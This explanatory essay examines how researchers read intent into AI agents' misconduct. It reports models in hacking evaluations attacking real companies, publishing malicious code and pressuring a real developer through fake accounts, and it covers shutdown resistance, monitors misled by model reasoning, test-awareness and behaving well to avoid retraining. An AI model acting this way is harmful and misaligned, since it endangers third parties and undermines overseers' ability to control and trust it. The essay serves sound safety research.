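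People tend to interpret AI systems using what they know about other people. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), observers watched AI agents that learn by trial and error and described them as having goals, remembering past experience, weighing options and following strategies. The researchers suggest that the observers may have seen more deliberate strategy than there was.

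## How researchers have read intent into the conduct of AI agents

In July 2026 Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs of its Claude models and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's computer systems. The runs were hacking exercises in which the model had to find secret information on a practice network. According to the instructions, the network was a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had given the models access. Nobody had told the models to attack a real organisation, so Anthropic had to work out whether they knew they were doing so.

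### Anthropic's first reading

Claude Opus 4.7 could not get what it needed from its fictional target and attacked a real company with almost the same name. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model broke into a company's system, then recognised that the company was real and stopped.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the incidents more to the faulty set-up than to the models. The models had mostly described what they found as part of the exercise in their written reasoning, and the company took this to be what they believed. The company was also somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped without being asked.

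Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the program on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated. Some of its reasoning looked odd, because it counted the computers' date of 2026 as evidence of a simulation even though the year was correct.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two faults in the models as well as the faulty set-up, but left open whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that their targets were real. In September, after more tests and the discovery of a fourth incident, Anthropic said it had been wrong to make strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements. It now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, meaning the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and to recklessness, meaning they kept pursuing the task even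 when doing so could cause harm.

### The evidence that changed the reading

Anthropic's researchers cut the record of a model's run at a chosen moment, edited it, and let the model continue from there many times. This came close to changing one fact in the past and seeing what the model would do differently, which a detective cannot do with a suspect.

In replays with Mythos 5, the researchers stepped in just before it committed to publishing the program and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the signs. The researchers then inserted a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet. After reading this, Mythos 5 never published the program by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated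 way to do so.

If Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake, stronger evidence should have changed its actions as well as its words. If it had been indifferent to harming real people, the plain statement should have made no difference. The results instead fit a model that resolved any remaining doubt in favour of finishing its task.

Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run separately. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, whereas the original had clearly done so for about 1%. This comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the researchers asked the copies whether each piece was real, while the original was busy with another task and had reason to doubt the evidence after being told that it was in a simulation.

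The answers Mythos 5 gave under questioning are harder to explain as an honest mistake. Researchers paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of answers, but by the time it published the program, it almost never did. It was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that its answer was a private note the operators would not read (27% against 13%). When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back 7% of the time.

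Opus 4.7 went wrong in a different way. It wrote that the company was real but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. The researchers therefore varied the evidence about whether the company was real separately from the evidence about permission:

| Change to the record | Replays in which Opus 4.7 accessed or attacked the real company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Added proof that the company was real | 67% |
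| Added notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Added note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Most of the remaining 23% only read information. Proof that the company was real made no difference because Opus 4.7 already treated the company as real, but the model responded strongly to evidence that it lacked permission. Its main failing was hardly ever checking whether it had permission.

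The research model had looked best in July because it stopped. When Anthropic replayed its run from the point where it had stopped, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The original run may have been a lucky exception, though a model with many chances to stop might eventually do so. But when researchers told it that it could abandon a broken exercise without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its original target.

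Anthropic also used interpretability tools to look for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down. In 44 of the 234 steps where the model called its surroundings simulated, a tool that translates internal activity into English produced some indication that they were real. The tool's output can be false, and Anthropic treats this evidence as weak.

The company found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they were doing. On its account, they resemble the man who keeps pumping poisoned water into a house because it is his job, in that they did not aim to cause harm but did not reliably stop to avoid it.

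In September Anthropic agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. For an initial eight weeks, the agreement gave METR wide access to records and to employees who could share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026. According to The Decoder, METR thinks that investigators of serious incidents should ask what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them.

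Anthropic has a partial explanation for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. During the model's final training, it left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. A version trained with more of these exercises later averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake, but it has not found a single root cause for the bias.

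### A gap between answers and actions

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026. This time the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. The model took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code into a real person's software project and created fake accounts to pressure that person. Its reasoning described the people it targeted as "personas" in the exercise.

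In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on to continue its task. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's owner was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulated copy of the incident or asked it about the situation.

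After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Someone who had only interviewed the model would have concluded that it understood the limits, but would have badly mispredicted its behaviour. Five of the six other models in the comparison also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would cause harm.

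Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, probably to finish its task. For example, it noticed that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the owner was an AI, although a human who used such an assistant would have left the same instructions. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the owner was simulated. Less capable Claude models made fewer such arguments, so a lack of ability does not explain the errors.

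Another explanation is habit. Anthropic notes that much of its models' training takes place in simulations, which may incline them to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. This would also make the errors point in one direction. Researchers could separate the two explanations with a task that is easier to finish if the other person is real. A model that assumes simulation out of habit should make the same errors as before, while one that reasons towards whatever helps its task should start making the opposite errors.

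### Models that resisted being shut down

Changing one condition at a time can also make a model's behaviour look less sinister. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next one. Some models interfered with the shutdown so that they could continue. OpenAI's o3 did this in 7 of 100 runs even though its instructions were to allow the shutdown.

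o3 may have resisted shutdown without wanting to survive. Palisade suggested that training had rewarded models more for getting round obstacles than for following instructions. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind read the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in Palisade's test and found that it treated the maths problems as its main job and the shutdown as an obstacle. Its instructions were to do both, with no indication of which mattered more. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority, Gemini stopped resisting, and so did o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini.

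The three explanations predict different responses to different changes:

| Change to the test | The model wants to keep running | The model is set on finishing its task | The instructions were unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that shutdown takes priority | Still resists | May still resist | Complies |
| Give the warning after the last problem | Still resists | Complies | Complies |
| Say that the model will never run again | Resists more | No change | No change |

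Rajamanoharan and Nanda made the first change, and their result supports unclear instructions as the explanation for the behaviour of the models they tested. It counts against a strong drive for self-preservation, but a weak drive that gives way to a clear order would produce the same result.

Palisade replied in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), which tested more models and more variations. Clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it in every model, and in some conditions a model interfered with the shutdown 97% of the time. Ambiguous instructions therefore cannot fully explain the resistance. Models also resisted more when told that they would never run again. That is consistent with self-preservation, but also with a model playing a threatened machine, a common role in the fiction that models are trained on.

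Palisade has also argued that it is worrying in itself that nobody can fully explain such behaviour. This is fair, since an operator who needs to switch off an AI system has a problem whether the system is trying to protect itself or to finish its maths problems. But the remedy depends on the motive. Better instructions would help if the original ones were ambiguous, while a model that was trying to keep running might ignore them when it mattered most.

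### The comparison with ape-language research

Psychologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when several teams tried to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe reportedly signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan, which looked like she had invented a new phrase. But she might have been naming the water and then the bird, and researchers could not tell which from one occasion. Herbert Terrace, who led a project with a chimpanzee named Nim, at first thought Nim was forming sentences. When he studied the video recordings, he found that Nim was often copying signs his teachers had just made.

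Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), argue that research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, is repeating these mistakes. They criticise it for relying on striking anecdotes, omitting control conditions, lacking a clear theory of what scheming is, and describing models in language that assumes human-like beliefs and desires. They want more rigorous research and do not claim that the risk is imaginary.

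Anthropic's July report shows the danger of relying on anecdotes, even reassuring ones. The research model stopped in one run, which looked like evidence of better judgement until replays showed how rarely it did so. The shutdown dispute shows why controls are needed, because researchers using the original instructions could not distinguish a wish to survive from confusion about priorities.

The criticism of language is harder to answer. "Motivated reasoning" comes from the study of people and may suggest that the model privately knows the truth and is arguing itself out of it. Anthropic faces this difficulty with its interpretability tool, which sometimes described Mythos 5 as "building a justification for continuing". As the company points out, the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the tool may only have been describing the text. Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty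 by reporting what they measured, for instance that added evidence changed the model's statements but not its actions.

Those who think the warnings are justified can reasonably answer the complaint about anecdotes by saying that a single case can show a behaviour is possible, even though it cannot show how common it is. A rare failure by an AI agent may still do serious damage. By 2026 the cases also included harm to real organisations, which cannot be dismissed as an artificial test. Anthropic calls them "valuable warning shots".

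The British investigation also meets several of the demands in *Lessons from a Chimp*, some of whose authors worked at the same institute. It compared several models, varied the evidence step by step and measured actions separately from statements. Järviniemi and colleagues still concluded that the problem was real and not confined to one model. In a further set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and five of the seven other models did so at least occasionally.

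### Suspicion of tests and the limits of stated reasoning

In those scenarios, neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ever tried to deliver harmful code, but their written reasoning differed. When Opus 5.5 held back, it mainly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles. If its stated reasons were its real ones, GPT-5.5 might attack once the obstacles were gone.

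Written reasoning is therefore valuable evidence of intent, and the British researchers say they could not have understood the incident without it. But it can mislead, because it comes from the model under investigation. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which led it to treat everything as simulated, and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. Ignoring the reasoning can also let harm go unnoticed. In the research model's case, the monitor raised the alarm only because the model had written about the harm it was causing.

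A model's suspicion that it is in a test can also distort the results in either direction. The model may behave worse than it would in real use if it thinks its surroundings are fake and expects no harm to follow, or better if it thinks researchers are checking its conduct. In the simulated scenarios, GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver harmful code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it correctly described the results it was receiving as fabricated in its reasoning, so it is hard to say what it would have done on the real internet.

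Newer Claude models behaved much better than Mythos 5 in these scenarios. They were also far more likely to raise the possibility that someone was testing their conduct, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement came from better aims and how much from better recognition of tests. Successive OpenAI models also recognised the simulation more often. The share of runs in which a model's reasoning described its results as fabricated was below 10% for GPT-5.5, 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 89% for GPT-6 Astra.

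Bad results are still informative, because a model that believes nothing is at stake can be wrong. Mythos 5 also said that its surroundings were simulated when they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful actions in a test as important evidence even when the model has said that the test is a simulation. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence, because the model may behave differently when it thinks the situation is real.

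A model could also take into account how its answers would affect its training. A model that behaved well to keep training from changing it would look just like a model that training had improved. Researchers might spot the difference if the model wrote down this reasoning.
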